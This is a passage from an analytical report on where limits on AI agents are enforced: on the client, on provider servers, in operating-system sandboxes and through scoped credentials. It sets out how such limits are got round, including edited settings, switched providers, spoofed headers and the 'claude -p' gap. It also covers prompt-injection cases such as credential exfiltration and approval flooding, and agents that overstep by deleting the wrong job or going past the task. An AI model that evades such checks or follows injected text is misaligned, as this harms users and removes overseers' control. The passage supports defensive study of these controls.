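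The server can at least require the acknowledgement. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer's program left it out, and OpenAI's server returned an error instead of the next action. The developer asked how to stop the error or have the model ignore it and continue. He later quoted a warning that his application might be about to perform malicious or unauthorized actions, and asked how to acknowledge it. His program could acknowledge the warning by copying its details into the next message.

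### What Google can learn from the reply

The acknowledgement indicates that the developer's program handled the warning, and it gives Google a record to point to if the purchase leads to a dispute. But it does not identify anyone who agreed or show that anyone saw the explanation. Google also cannot tell from it whether the client clicked before asking.

The acknowledgement is unsigned, so under Wang and colleagues' rule it is only the developer's statement about what happened on her side of the connection.

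The client also supplies the screenshots, so a dishonest developer could paint over the word "Pay" before sending one, and the safety system might then classify the click as harmless. She has little reason to do this, though, because setting a field to true is easier.

Response times might reveal whether anyone is supervising an agent. A person needs a few seconds to read a warning, so an agent that acknowledges every warning within a fraction of a second, day and night, probably has nobody watching it. But a slow reply doesn't show that someone read the warning, because the developer can add a random delay and a user might click yes without reading.

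To learn more, Google would need an answer that does not pass through the developer's program. It could send the question to the user's phone and withhold the click until the user replied. Banks already confirm some card payments this way. But Google's contract is with the developer, and Google may not know who her users are. Even a direct answer would only show that somebody, or a script on the phone, had pressed a button.

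The developer can also ask for fewer confirmations by listing, in each request, categories for the safety system to disregard, such as changes to files. Google treats the list as a preference and warns that the server may still require confirmation. Google can also scan screenshots for hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, but only if the developer turns this check on. Anthropic keeps more control over the classifiers that protect its computer-use tool. It says that developers who want to turn them off, perhaps because no person supervises their agent, must contact support. A server-side check therefore restrains the developer only to the extent that the provider controls whether it runs.

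### What the contract adds

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, also require developers who use agentic services to promise that they "will not automatically bypass any requests for human confirmation". Developers accept sole responsibility for what the agent does, including for connecting it to data and accounts and for supervising it. A developer who ships the unchanged sample function would seem to break the promise about confirmation, even though her program sends exactly what the server requires.

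The promise matters most to companies that Google can identify and that would suffer if they lost access to its models, because it gives their lawyers and managers a reason to insist on a real prompt. It probably does much less to deter somebody who opens an account under a false name, for the same reason that copyright law closed 321 Studios but has struggled to reach voices38.

Even a developer who keeps the promise may not provide much supervision. The terms forbid automatic bypassing, but a user who manually approves 50 warnings in a row without reading them doesn't break that rule.

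Google also has to notice a breach before it can act on it. For paid services, it logs prompts and responses for a limited period to detect violations of its use policy and to meet legal requirements. These logs might reveal an agent being used for fraud, but they would be much weaker evidence of whether the user was asked to confirm an action, because the only direct record of the confirmation is the field that the developer's own program filled in.

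### Clients that have clients

A company can be the server in one connection and the client in another. In its terms, Google calls the websites and applications that developers build on its models "API Clients", although these usually serve customers of their own.

Suppose a travel company's website offers an agent that books hotels. The customer types her request in a browser. The company's server runs the harness, which stops after 20 steps and makes no booking until the customer clicks a button to approve it. The harness sends requests to Google's server for the model's next action.

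The customer can't remove either limit. She can edit the page in her browser, but the step counter and the code that waits for her approval are on the company's machine. She could write a script to press the button for her, but the company would still have an approval from her account.

Both limits are code in the company's own program. If managers decide that the approval button reduces sales, an engineer can delete it. Google's server would still receive an acknowledgement for each booking, and the customer might learn of the change only from her card statement. A company's statement that it enforces a limit on a server can give a customer some comfort, but it can't reassure a regulator who wants to restrain the company.

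Many developers also rent the browser or desktop that the agent operates, which adds another company to the chain. OpenAI lists several companies that provide these and suggests using the companies' network rules to restrict which sites an agent can reach. Such a rule binds the agent and the end user because it runs on the rental company's machines. But the developer sets it through her own account and can remove it. A rule that the rental company imposed on all its customers would bind her too, until she switched suppliers or ran a browser herself.

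Providers use instructions and contracts to pass duties down this chain. Anthropic tells developers to inform their end users of the risks and get their consent before enabling computer use in a product. The consent screen, if there is one, is part of the developer's product, so Anthropic has no better view of it than Google has of a confirmation prompt.

The travel company's limits also apply only to its own agent. The customer could open an account with Google, write her own harness and ask the same model to book a hotel without any cap, though she would have to use her own card and logins. The company's server protects the accounts and data the company controls, but it can't restrict what she does with the model elsewhere.

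### Company rules on an employee's laptop

Anthropic writes the harness for Claude Code, its programming agent, and users install it. The harness usually runs on the programmer's own computer, while the model runs on a provider's servers. An employer may want the same rules on every copy its staff use. The sample policy in Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* forbids the agent to read certain files that may contain secrets, disables a mode that skips permission prompts, and makes Claude Code ignore any permission rules that employees write.

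An administrator can distribute such a policy through Anthropic's servers by entering it on a website. Each employee's copy of Claude Code downloads the policy at startup, saves it to disk and checks for changes every hour. When the model outputs a request to read a forbidden file, Claude Code checks the request against the saved rules and blocks it, so the policy is enforced on the employee's laptop rather than on the server.

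Anthropic acknowledges this in its documentation, where it calls these settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a computer that the employer does not manage, an employee can get around them without an administrator's password. Anthropic also lists what happens when users interfere:

| What the user does | What happens to the employer's settings |
| --- | --- |
| Edits the saved copy | The edited version applies at startup, and the next successful download restores most of the correct settings at once |
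| Deletes the saved copy | Claude Code behaves as on a first launch, when a session may open before the settings arrive |
| Runs a modified version of Claude Code | The user can bypass any client-side control |
| Runs a version older than this feature | Claude Code never downloads the settings |
| Signs in with an account outside the organization | The settings do not arrive |
| Connects Claude Code to another model provider | Claude Code skips the download |
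| Intercepts or redirects the network traffic | The settings may change on the way |

Several of these require no programming. For instance, an employee with an account on Amazon's cloud service can switch providers by setting a single variable that Claude Code reads when it starts. The employer can't reverse this through the server-managed settings, because Claude Code doesn't download them after the switch.

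An employer's settings can also fail to apply by accident. Anthropic explains that a company's API keys may belong to a different organization in Anthropic's records than its staff accounts do. An automated job that signs in with such a key does not receive the rules the company wrote for its staff.

Network failures raise a similar problem. By default, if Claude Code cannot download the settings, it uses the saved copy, and if there is none it generally starts without them. An administrator can instead make Claude Code exit unless it gets a fresh copy, which prevents honest employees from working under missing or outdated rules. But the code that makes it exit is also on the laptop, like the code that stops Marvel's Midnight Suns when its online token has expired, so a modified version of Claude Code could leave it out.

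Some of the settings can also put the employee at risk, because they run commands on her computer or redirect its network traffic. In interactive sessions, Claude Code therefore shows her these settings and asks for her approval before applying them. If she refuses, the program exits. This approval step limits what the employer's server can do to a laptop that the employer doesn't fully control.

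Anthropic recommends a stronger method for employers that manage their staff's computers. With device-management software, the IT department can store the policy where an ordinary user account cannot change it. This restores something like Anderson's arrangement, in which somebody other than the user guards the machine. It works less well if the employee has administrator rights because, as Anthropic notes, she can then edit the policy itself. This is one reason management software can reinstall the policy on a schedule.

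The rules also have to describe the forbidden action correctly. A company might try to stop the agent from downloading files by forbidding commands that begin with "curl", a common download program. Anthropic warns that this rule matches the command only as the model writes it, so it misses the same program called by its full path or from inside another command. The agent could therefore still download the file even if an employee changed no settings. To limit downloads regardless of how a command is worded, Anthropic recommends confining the agent to a sandbox that can reach only approved network addresses.

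Even a correct policy that no employee can edit applies only to Claude Code and, as Anthropic points out, does not cover a developer who calls the API from another tool. To cover other tools, the employer would also have to control which programs run on the laptop, or Anthropic would have to refuse requests from harnesses it had not approved. Anthropic lets companies restrict, from their own network, which organizations' accounts their staff can use. This makes it harder for an employee to avoid the policy by signing in with a personal account at the office, but it does not cover a personal laptop on a home connection.

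## Agency limits on the provider's servers

An employee who alters Claude Code on her own laptop can't alter the model behind it. The weights of Anthropic's Claude models stay on servers run by Anthropic or a few large cloud companies, and her program has to send a request there each time it needs the model's next action. Anthropic can therefore put a check where the customer can't reach it, as the kettle shop did when it moved the price into its own database.

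### One request and its checks

Suppose a developer's kettle agent uses Anthropic's API. Between the agent's request and the end of the model's reply, Anthropic can intervene at roughly these points:

1. **Account.** The server reads the key that came with the request and finds the account it belongs to. If Anthropic has suspended the account, the request goes no further.
2. **Quantity.** The server checks the account's rate limit, which caps how much it can use in a given period, and whether the customer has credit left.
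3. **Input.** The server returns an error if the request fails its validation checks.
4. **Classifiers on the request.** Small AI systems look for forbidden subjects. If one of them fires, the server can decline before the model has written anything, or give the request to a weaker model.
5. **The model.** Claude may decline because of its training. Anthropic can also add instructions to the system prompt when it suspects misuse, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains.
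6. **Classifiers on the reply.** The server sends the reply piece by piece as the model writes it, and a classifier can cut it off partway.
7. **Tools.** If the model calls a tool that Anthropic runs, such as web search, the search happens on Anthropic's side and Anthropic can prevent it.

Afterwards, Anthropic's staff can look for patterns of violations and act against the account responsible. Casper and colleagues list identity checks, monitoring for misuse and withdrawing a faulty model among the controls available to a closed provider but not to the publisher of an open-weight model.

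The developer can't delete these checks or send her request around them, so they meet the first two of Anderson's requirements but not his third, that people can test the mechanism completely. A classifier is a neural network, and it will sometimes miss a harmful request or block a harmless one.

False positives were very common when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model that could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. When the classifier fired, the server passed the question to Opus 5, which knows less biology, so people who wanted help with their lab results lost access to the better model, as did anyone planning a weapon. Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch and retrained it on new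 data based on those rules. In August 2026 the new version reduced these hand-overs by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Anthropic says the classifier still generally fires on harmful questions, but gives no rate for the ones it misses.

Anthropic changed this safeguard by retraining a separate classifier on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. If the new version had let too much through, Anthropic could have restored the old one. OpenAI could not do this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss.

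Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the subjects that the classifiers cover: cyberattacks, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning, and a catch-all category for other breaches of the usage policy. None of the four named subjects is autonomy. Classifiers for cyberattacks or biology are not designed to flag an agent that buys 2,000 kettles without asking anyone.

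### What Anthropic can stop when an agent acts

The provider's server controls text completely, because nobody can read a reply it doesn't send. Its control over actions depends on where they happen. In what Anthropic's *How tool use works* calls the most common case, the developer's harness runs the tools. Anthropic receives the developer's description of each tool and later the result the harness reports, but never the tool's code. A tool whose description mentions only looking up prices could also buy the product, and the harness could then report the price without mentioning the purchase.

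Anthropic can still halt such an agent by declining to answer, because the harness can't get the agent's next action without the model. This won't undo a purchase the harness has already made, and the developer may be able to continue the task with another company's model.

Anthropic runs a few tools itself, including web search and code execution. A single request can trigger several searches, and the server limits how many rounds the model can go through before it has to return a response. When the model reaches this limit, the server marks the response as paused, and the developer can send the conversation back to let the model continue. She can't change the limit, but it doesn't restrict how long her agent works, because Anthropic routinely lets her resume. A limit set on a server binds developers only if the company running the server intends it to.

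In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the harness too. The customer chooses the task, the tools and the guardrails. Anthropic's computers run the loop and execute the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Anthropic also hosts. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result. If a classifier declines a turn, the turn ends and the session goes idle, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The customer can also interrupt a running agent, as Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* explains.

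If the kettle agent runs this way, Anthropic no longer depends on the developer's account of what happened. The code that would click "Pay" runs on Anthropic's machine, so Anthropic could stop it before the click or cut the sandbox's connection to the shop. It might not do so for an ordinary purchase, since the customer sets most of the guardrails.

Many businesses don't want their files to leave their own network. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes one intermediate arrangement, in which the agent loop runs on Anthropic's servers while the tools run on the customer's computers. Anthropic also lets customers host the whole service themselves.

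| Arrangement | Who runs the loop | Where actions happen | What Anthropic can stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API with the developer's own harness | Developer | Developer's machines | The model's next reply |
| Managed Agents, customer's sandbox | Anthropic | Customer's machines | The next reply, or a tool call before it reaches the customer |
| Managed Agents, Anthropic's sandbox | Anthropic | Anthropic's machines | The next reply, a tool call, or code that is already running |
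| Managed Agents, hosted by the customer | Customer | Customer's machines | The model's next reply |

In the second arrangement, Anthropic has a complete log, but the results in it are whatever the customer's machines send back. The bank that wants to keep its data in its own machine room therefore has a good reason to choose a design that gives Anthropic less control over the agent.

### The dispute over unofficial harnesses

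Most agents run in a harness that the provider doesn't host, so a provider might want to serve only harnesses it trusts. Anthropic tried this in 2026, mainly for commercial reasons, and the attempt lasted months.

Developers who use Anthropic's API pay for every token, while subscribers pay a flat fee ($200 a month for a Max plan at the time) and can use Claude Code up to certain limits. VentureBeat quotes a user who estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use tokens that would cost more than $1,000 through the API. Heavy users could therefore save a lot of money with a subscription, if Anthropic's server identified their program as Claude Code.

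OpenCode, a popular open-source coding agent, signed in with its user's subscription and sent the same headers as Claude Code. Headers are lines of information that accompany a request. The client writes them, so they are no better as proof than the referrer was in the old shopping programs.

In January 2026 Anthropic tightened its server's checks and shut OpenCode out of its subscriptions. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that unofficial harnesses caused bugs and patterns of use that Anthropic couldn't diagnose, and that users often blamed the model when a harness failed. He also acknowledged that automatic abuse filters had banned some accounts by mistake, and said Anthropic was reversing those bans. Many developers thought the real reason was cost. Cost was probably at least part of it, because Anthropic cited its limited capacity when it tightened its restrictions further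 in April.

OpenCode responded with its own $200 plan, which reportedly used a business API, and said it would work with OpenAI to let subscribers to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use their plans in OpenCode. In March, Anthropic sent the project legal threats, and OpenCode removed its built-in Claude sign-in. The programmer alex000kim (2026) recounts this in a post about Claude Code's source code, which Anthropic had accidentally published on 31 March.

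The source code contained a stronger check than headers. Claude Code can put a row of zeros in each request, which a lower layer of the program replaces with a computed value just before sending. The server uses this value to check whether the request came from a genuine copy of Claude Code. alex000kim likened this to copy protection for API calls. Trusted hardware provides a similar proof using a signing key sealed in a chip, but Claude Code has to compute the value in software on the user's computer. Everyone who installs the program therefore gets a working copy of the method, much as every licensed DVD program contained a player key. alex000kim thought a determined developer could get around the check before long, and did not know whether the server rejected requests that failed it or only recorded them.

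On 4 April Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans' normal allowance with outside harnesses, and offered to bill that use separately. The restriction applied first to OpenClaw, an agent that people leave running all day to browse the web, manage calendars and answer messages. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that one such agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 of API tokens in a day, five to 25 times the monthly price of the Max plan. An estimated 135,000 copies were running. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said Anthropic had not built its subscriptions for this kind of use. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open-source software. Also in April, Anthropic suspended Steinberger's own account over "suspicious"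 activity. According to dev.ua's *Anthropic temporarily bans OpenClaw creator from accessing Claude*, he regained access within hours, after his post about the suspension went viral.

The new rule had a large gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) reports that subscribers could still run OpenClaw through Claude Code itself, using "claude -p", a command that lets another program give Claude Code a task. The requests then came from a real copy of Claude Code, so they would pass any test of the program's identity. Anthropic's server was in the same position as a game server that receives legal moves from an auto-aim program.

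In May Anthropic announced a compromise. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reported that outside tools would officially return to paid plans but draw on a separate monthly credit. The credit would range from $20 to $200 depending on the plan, with further use charged at API prices. It would also cover "claude -p" and the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents. Subscribers reacted angrily, and some said they were leaving for Codex. Anthropic paused the change just before its 15 June start, and the separate credit never took effect. In October, Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirmed that the SDK and "claude -p" still counted against a subscriber's ordinary limits.

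Anthropic's terms still forbid outside developers from offering Claude sign-in in their own products or routing their users' requests through subscription plans, and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce this without notice. Google has had a similar dispute with subscribers to its coding tool Antigravity. One subscriber asked the company to slow heavy users down instead of banning them, in a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*.

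Anthropic's server counts tokens itself, so it can cap an account's total use regardless of which program sends the requests. Charging outside tools separately or blocking them is harder, because the server must first identify the program using only information that comes from the client. If it misidentifies the program, a paying customer can lose access.

The same would be true of a safety rule. If Anthropic decided to serve only harnesses that prompt a person for confirmation before spending money, its server would have to infer from the client's own messages that a request came from such a harness. It would also have to infer from those messages that a person had answered the prompt, as in Google's confirmation exchange.

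### Tasks in pieces

The text a classifier receives is often not enough to determine whether a task is harmful. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Both a poisoner and a pharmacology student might want to know how they did this. Anthropic says sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

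The ambiguity grows when someone splits a project into many requests, each of which an honest person might make. A provider can review one account's history and see what the requests would accomplish together. This is harder if the requests come through several accounts, and the provider can't do it alone if some of them go to a different provider.

A broad classifier resists this better than a narrow one, because it also stops the innocent-looking pieces. Fable 5's first biology classifier was broad, but Anthropic narrowed it because it stopped too many ordinary users. The narrower version still hands over questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't do much of their work with Fable 5. Life scientists who pass the identity check in Anthropic's verification programme get looser safeguards on several other models.

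Anthropic also uses pricing to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. It normally charges nothing if a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, but it does charge in three categories: biology, the development of rival models and the copying of its own models. It chose these because its classifiers produce the fewest false positives there. The charge may matter to someone who sends a hundred thousand probing requests, but it is trivial for someone who sends ten.

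Agents make the problem worse because their work already consists of many small, mostly routine requests. A request to read a web page or click a button looks the same in a harmless task as in a fraud. A hosted agent's complete log helps because the provider can see the whole sequence of actions instead of only the parts a developer chooses to report.

### Other people's accounts

Account controls depend on the person using an account being the one who opened it. Someone who buys access from a reseller or uses a stolen key never faces the provider's identity check, because the reseller or the theft victim has already passed it. The provider may notice an unusual volume of requests and suspend the account. If the key was stolen, the suspension also cuts off the owner, while the thief can move on to another key. Anthropic's terms forbid reselling access to Claude, which gives the company grounds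 to close a reseller's accounts once it finds them.

Even a legitimate intermediary can hide the customer from the provider. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid companies to use its models to build competing ones, yet staff at the rival developer xAI used Claude through Cursor, another company's programming tool, until they lost access in January 2026. VentureBeat cites a memo in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. Anthropic had cut off OpenAI in August 2025 by revoking OpenAI's own API access, but xAI's access ran through Cursor. As a known business, Cursor had a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, whereas a criminal reseller would have no such reason to help.

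Governments also rely on providers to know their customers. The Decoder reported in June 2026 that the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off non-US citizens' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a related model without Fable's classifiers. Nobody could carry out such an order for weights that people have already downloaded. A provider can apply it to an API, but requests don't show a user's citizenship, so the provider can apply the order only as accurately as it has identified the people behind its accounts.

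### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who can't get a model's weights can still copy some of its behavior through distillation. A developer sends the model many prompts, records the answers and fine-tunes a second model on the pairs until it behaves more like the first. The second model is stored on the developer's own computer, so the original provider's classifiers, rate limits and logs don't apply to it, and the developer can remove any trained limits that survive the copying.

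Records of an agent at work are especially useful for copying a capable model, because they show which action the model takes after each result. Whoever makes the copy also chooses which records to use, and can drop those in which the model stopped to ask for approval.

A provider can't withhold its model's answers altogether, because it sells them. It can ration them, as the owner of one of Cheng's locked models can, and it can also reduce how much a copier learns from each one. For example, Claude reasons internally before it replies, and customers can request a summary of this reasoning. If a prompt asks Claude to reproduce the reasoning itself in its answer, a classifier may block the request.

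Claude Code's leaked source showed another defence against copying. When a certain setting is on, the program asks Anthropic's server to add descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions, so that anyone training a rival model on the recorded traffic would train it partly on false data. alex000kim expected a serious copier to get past this quickly and thought the real protection was probably legal. Legal protection would depend on finding someone to sue, as Denuvo's lawsuit did.

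All of these measures have to avoid penalizing honest customers, who also send large numbers of questions and keep the answers. Anthropic warns that ordinary machine-learning work can trigger its classifier for rival AI development.

### Switching to another model

A user can also take her task to a different model. The Next Web notes that OpenClaw works with models from several companies, including Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If Anthropic suspends her account, she can connect the same harness, with the same tools and logins, to another company's model. If every provider refused her, she could use an open-weight model.

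How much she would give up depends on how far the open-weight models trail. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the best of them six to 12 months behind the best closed models. The gap may have changed since, and it could be wider in a particular skill than the overall estimate, such as in the advanced biology for which Anthropic restricts Fable 5.

If those estimates still roughly hold, a closed provider that blocks a use of its newest model can delay a determined user's access to that level of general ability by six months to a year. That may be long enough to matter when the new ability is finding flaws in software, because maintainers can use the time to repair them. The delay matters much less for a limit on autonomy. An agent needs no recent advance to buy things without asking, since open-weight models could already click buttons a year ago.

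Few people own hardware that can run the largest open-weight models, so most who switch to one will rent it from a company that runs the weights on its servers. That company could check accounts, cap usage and classify requests as Anthropic does, and its customers could not remove those checks. But any company with enough hardware can download the same weights and offer them without the checks.

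## Limits that protect the user from the agent

In the examples so far, the person who held the client usually had a reason to get round the limit, such as a shopper who wanted a cheap kettle or a developer who didn't want her agent to stop and ask. But most people who run an agent on their own laptop want its limits to work, so that it buys one kettle and leaves their savings and files alone. They can't fully trust the model, or a stranger whose text the model has read.

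A check on the user's machine can limit the agent, because the user guards that machine and wants the check to work. The user corresponds to Anderson's operator, and the agent to the programs he wanted to confine. But the check fails if the agent can change it. An agent that runs under the user's account with unrestricted access to the command line can edit almost any file the user can, including the files that contain its limits.

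An agent can cause harm without hostile aims. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes overeager agents, which understand the task but go further than the user would allow, and agents that misjudge what an action will affect. In one case from the company's internal log, an agent told to cancel a user's job picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Agents can also cause harm through prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file and the model follows them as if its user had written them.

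### A boundary in the operating system

Claude Code's permission rules can miss a forbidden command that is worded differently. A sandbox avoids this problem by limiting what a command can access, regardless of its wording. Claude Code runs the agent's commands inside a boundary that macOS or Linux enforces, with a list of the folders and internet addresses they may use. The operating system applies the same list to every program that a command starts. If the agent writes a Python script that tries to delete the user's photographs from a folder that isn't on the list, the operating system blocks the deletion.

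By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. A command has to wait for approval before it can connect to a new internet address. Because these restrictions limit the damage, Claude Code can run most sandboxed commands without asking. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this cut permission prompts by 84 per cent.

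A sandbox enforced by the operating system comes close to a reference monitor. The agent can't alter the operating system from inside the sandbox, and every attempt to open a file goes through the operating system. An operating system is far too large to test completely, as Anderson found with GCOS III, but experts have been attacking these standard components for years. Anthropic reports that the components held up in its products, and that the failures came from code Anthropic had written around them.

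The sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and it covers only shell commands. As the University of Vermont explains, Claude Code can reach files through commands and the programs they start, or through its built-in file tools. The built-in tools run outside the sandbox and follow the permission rules instead.

Some commands don't work in a sandbox, so Claude can ask to rerun a failed command outside it. In manual mode the user must approve the rerun, but if she has turned permission checks off, the command runs without her approval. She can disable these reruns. If the sandbox can't start because a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed, though a setting makes the program exit instead. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) makes the general point that a sandbox limits an agent only if somebody has configured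 it correctly.

### Keeping the agent away from its own rules

Claude Code reads its user's rules from a plain-text settings file in the user's home folder. The sandbox normally stops commands from writing to it. But the user can turn off the sandbox's file protection and keep only its network restrictions. Anthropic warns that a command could then rewrite the settings file and give the agent wider access the next time it runs.

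Claude Code keeps a list of protected paths, which includes its own settings and the saved copy of an employer's policy. A user's general rule allowing edits does not cover writes to these files. In auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check, an AI classifier reviews the write. In the mode that skips permission checks, the write goes ahead.

A firmer solution is to store the rules where the agent's account can't write. Employers do this with managed settings on staff computers, and someone working alone can do something similar by running the agent under a second account without administrator rights. She can still read and change the rules from her main account.

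Anthropic notes that a user can also restrain herself by adding a setting to her own settings file that prevents her from switching off permission checks. She could delete the setting in a few seconds, but that extra step may be enough to stop her if her usual mistake is switching the checks off when she is in a hurry.

The strongest local arrangement puts the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, originally ran this way and could see only its own settings folder and the folder its user had chosen. With Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside, so persuasive hostile text or a careless click can let a command run outside. Anthropic explains that no component of the original Cowork could grant such an exception. The company later moved the agent's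 control loop outside the virtual machine, because the whole product was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start, but the agent's code still runs inside. Users can also share a folder as read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them.

### Credentials that grant only what the task needs

An agent that can't leave its sandbox can still do harm through the passwords and keys it holds. If it has the key to a company's database, the database will accept its commands wherever they come from. The usual precaution is to give the agent a credential that permits only what the task requires. For example, an agent that writes sales reports can have a key that lets it read the database but not change or delete anything.

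Cowork keeps the credentials already on the user's computer outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a session token that Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's own login. Because the credentials never enter the agent's environment, they can't leak from it through a mistake by the model or an attacker's instructions.

Training the model to be careful is less dependable than limiting what it can access. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send out login credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. It was trained to do what its user wants, and the request came from its user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped it.

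A network limit can also be too broad. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its list of approved addresses included them. An outside researcher found that hostile instructions could make the agent upload the user's files to a different customer's account at the same address. Anthropic's server could not detect the attack, because the upload looked like any other customer's. Anthropic fixed this with a filter inside the user's virtual machine that lets through only requests carrying that session's token. This check has to run on the client, since only the client can identify which account the agent is supposed to be using.

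In joint guidance on AI agents, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from four allied countries list privilege escalation as a risk, meaning that a program obtains more access than its owner intended (CISA, 2026). A narrow credential reduces this risk by giving the agent less access to misuse, but somebody has to decide in advance what access the task needs. If the credential is too narrow, the agent will fail halfway through the task, and its user may be tempted to give it her own credential.

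### Limits applied by the bank

Suppose the user gives her kettle agent a payment card with a $100 limit. The agent misreads a page and tries to spend $2,000. The bank's server compares the amount with the limit and declines the payment. The limit holds even if the agent has rewritten its settings, escaped its sandbox or taken over the whole laptop, because the bank enforces it on its own server.

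The kettle shop used the same remedy against CWE-602, but here the client is the agent rather than the shopper. The bank doesn't need to trust the agent or know which model runs it, and the limit would still hold if the user switched to a model whose safety training someone had removed.

A mail provider can issue a token that lets an agent read messages and write drafts but not send them. A cloud company can block a particular key from deleting backups. Programmers often use branch protection, a rule on the server that stores their code, to refuse changes to the main version until a second person has approved them. In auto mode, Claude Code normally lets its agent send changes to any branch of the project it is working on, but Anthropic notes that the server's branch protection still applies.

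These limits work only if the service can tell the agent from the user. If the user gives the agent her full bank login, it can open the settings page and raise the limit, and the bank will see a customer changing her own account. A code sent to her phone helps only if the agent can't read her messages. The agent therefore needs a separate credential that allows it to spend but not to change the limits. Anthropic considers it an open question whether agents in general should have their own identities or act with their users' permissions.

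A bank also knows little about what its customer asked for. A spending limit lets it stop a $2,000 payment, but not an $80 payment for a toaster the customer never requested. A game server has the same difficulty with a cheat that makes only legal moves. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked.

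### What users do with permission prompts

A permission prompt is meant to catch actions the user didn't ask for, since she knows what she requested. Claude Code originally prompted users before most commands and file changes. The prompt runs on the user's own computer and she has no motive to bypass it, so it should be a good check, but it works only if she reads it.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run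 almost anything.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Better evidence of carelessness is that the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval. They object fairly often to a plain-language proposal they can judge, but seldom to a technical command that is one of a hundred.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain harmful instructions that the prompt doesn't show.

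An attacker can also exploit the tedium of approving requests. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested flooding, in which a hijacked agent sends one approval request after another. Flooding worked against a simulated approver every time without limits on the number of requests, and 45 to 60 per cent of the time with them.

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

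Anthropic takes this to mean that these users have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That is plausible. Watching suits mistakes that a programmer can undo, but it is a poor defence against a payment or a deletion, which may be over before she notices. The figures also come from one company's product, which people use mainly for programming, and some of the change may only reflect users adjusting a default they never liked.

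### An automated reviewer

Auto mode replaces most prompts with review by a second AI model, the classifier. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and later on all plans. When the programming tool Cursor introduced its own automated review, Gomes and McPeak similarly explained that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

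Claude Code first checks each action against the user's own rules, ignoring any so broad that they would let the agent run arbitrary code. It then allows most reading and most edits inside the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which checks for actions that are destructive, send data outside or exceed what the user asked for. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

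The classifier Anthropic describes sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway the classifier's decision, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. If the agent proposes to send a file of passwords to an unknown website, the classifier can reject the action without seeing what prompted it.

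If a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, the classifier will block attempts to send her code to the server. But it rereads the conversation each time, and Claude Code may remove her instruction when it shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a rule instead.

### A verdict that the user's program carries out

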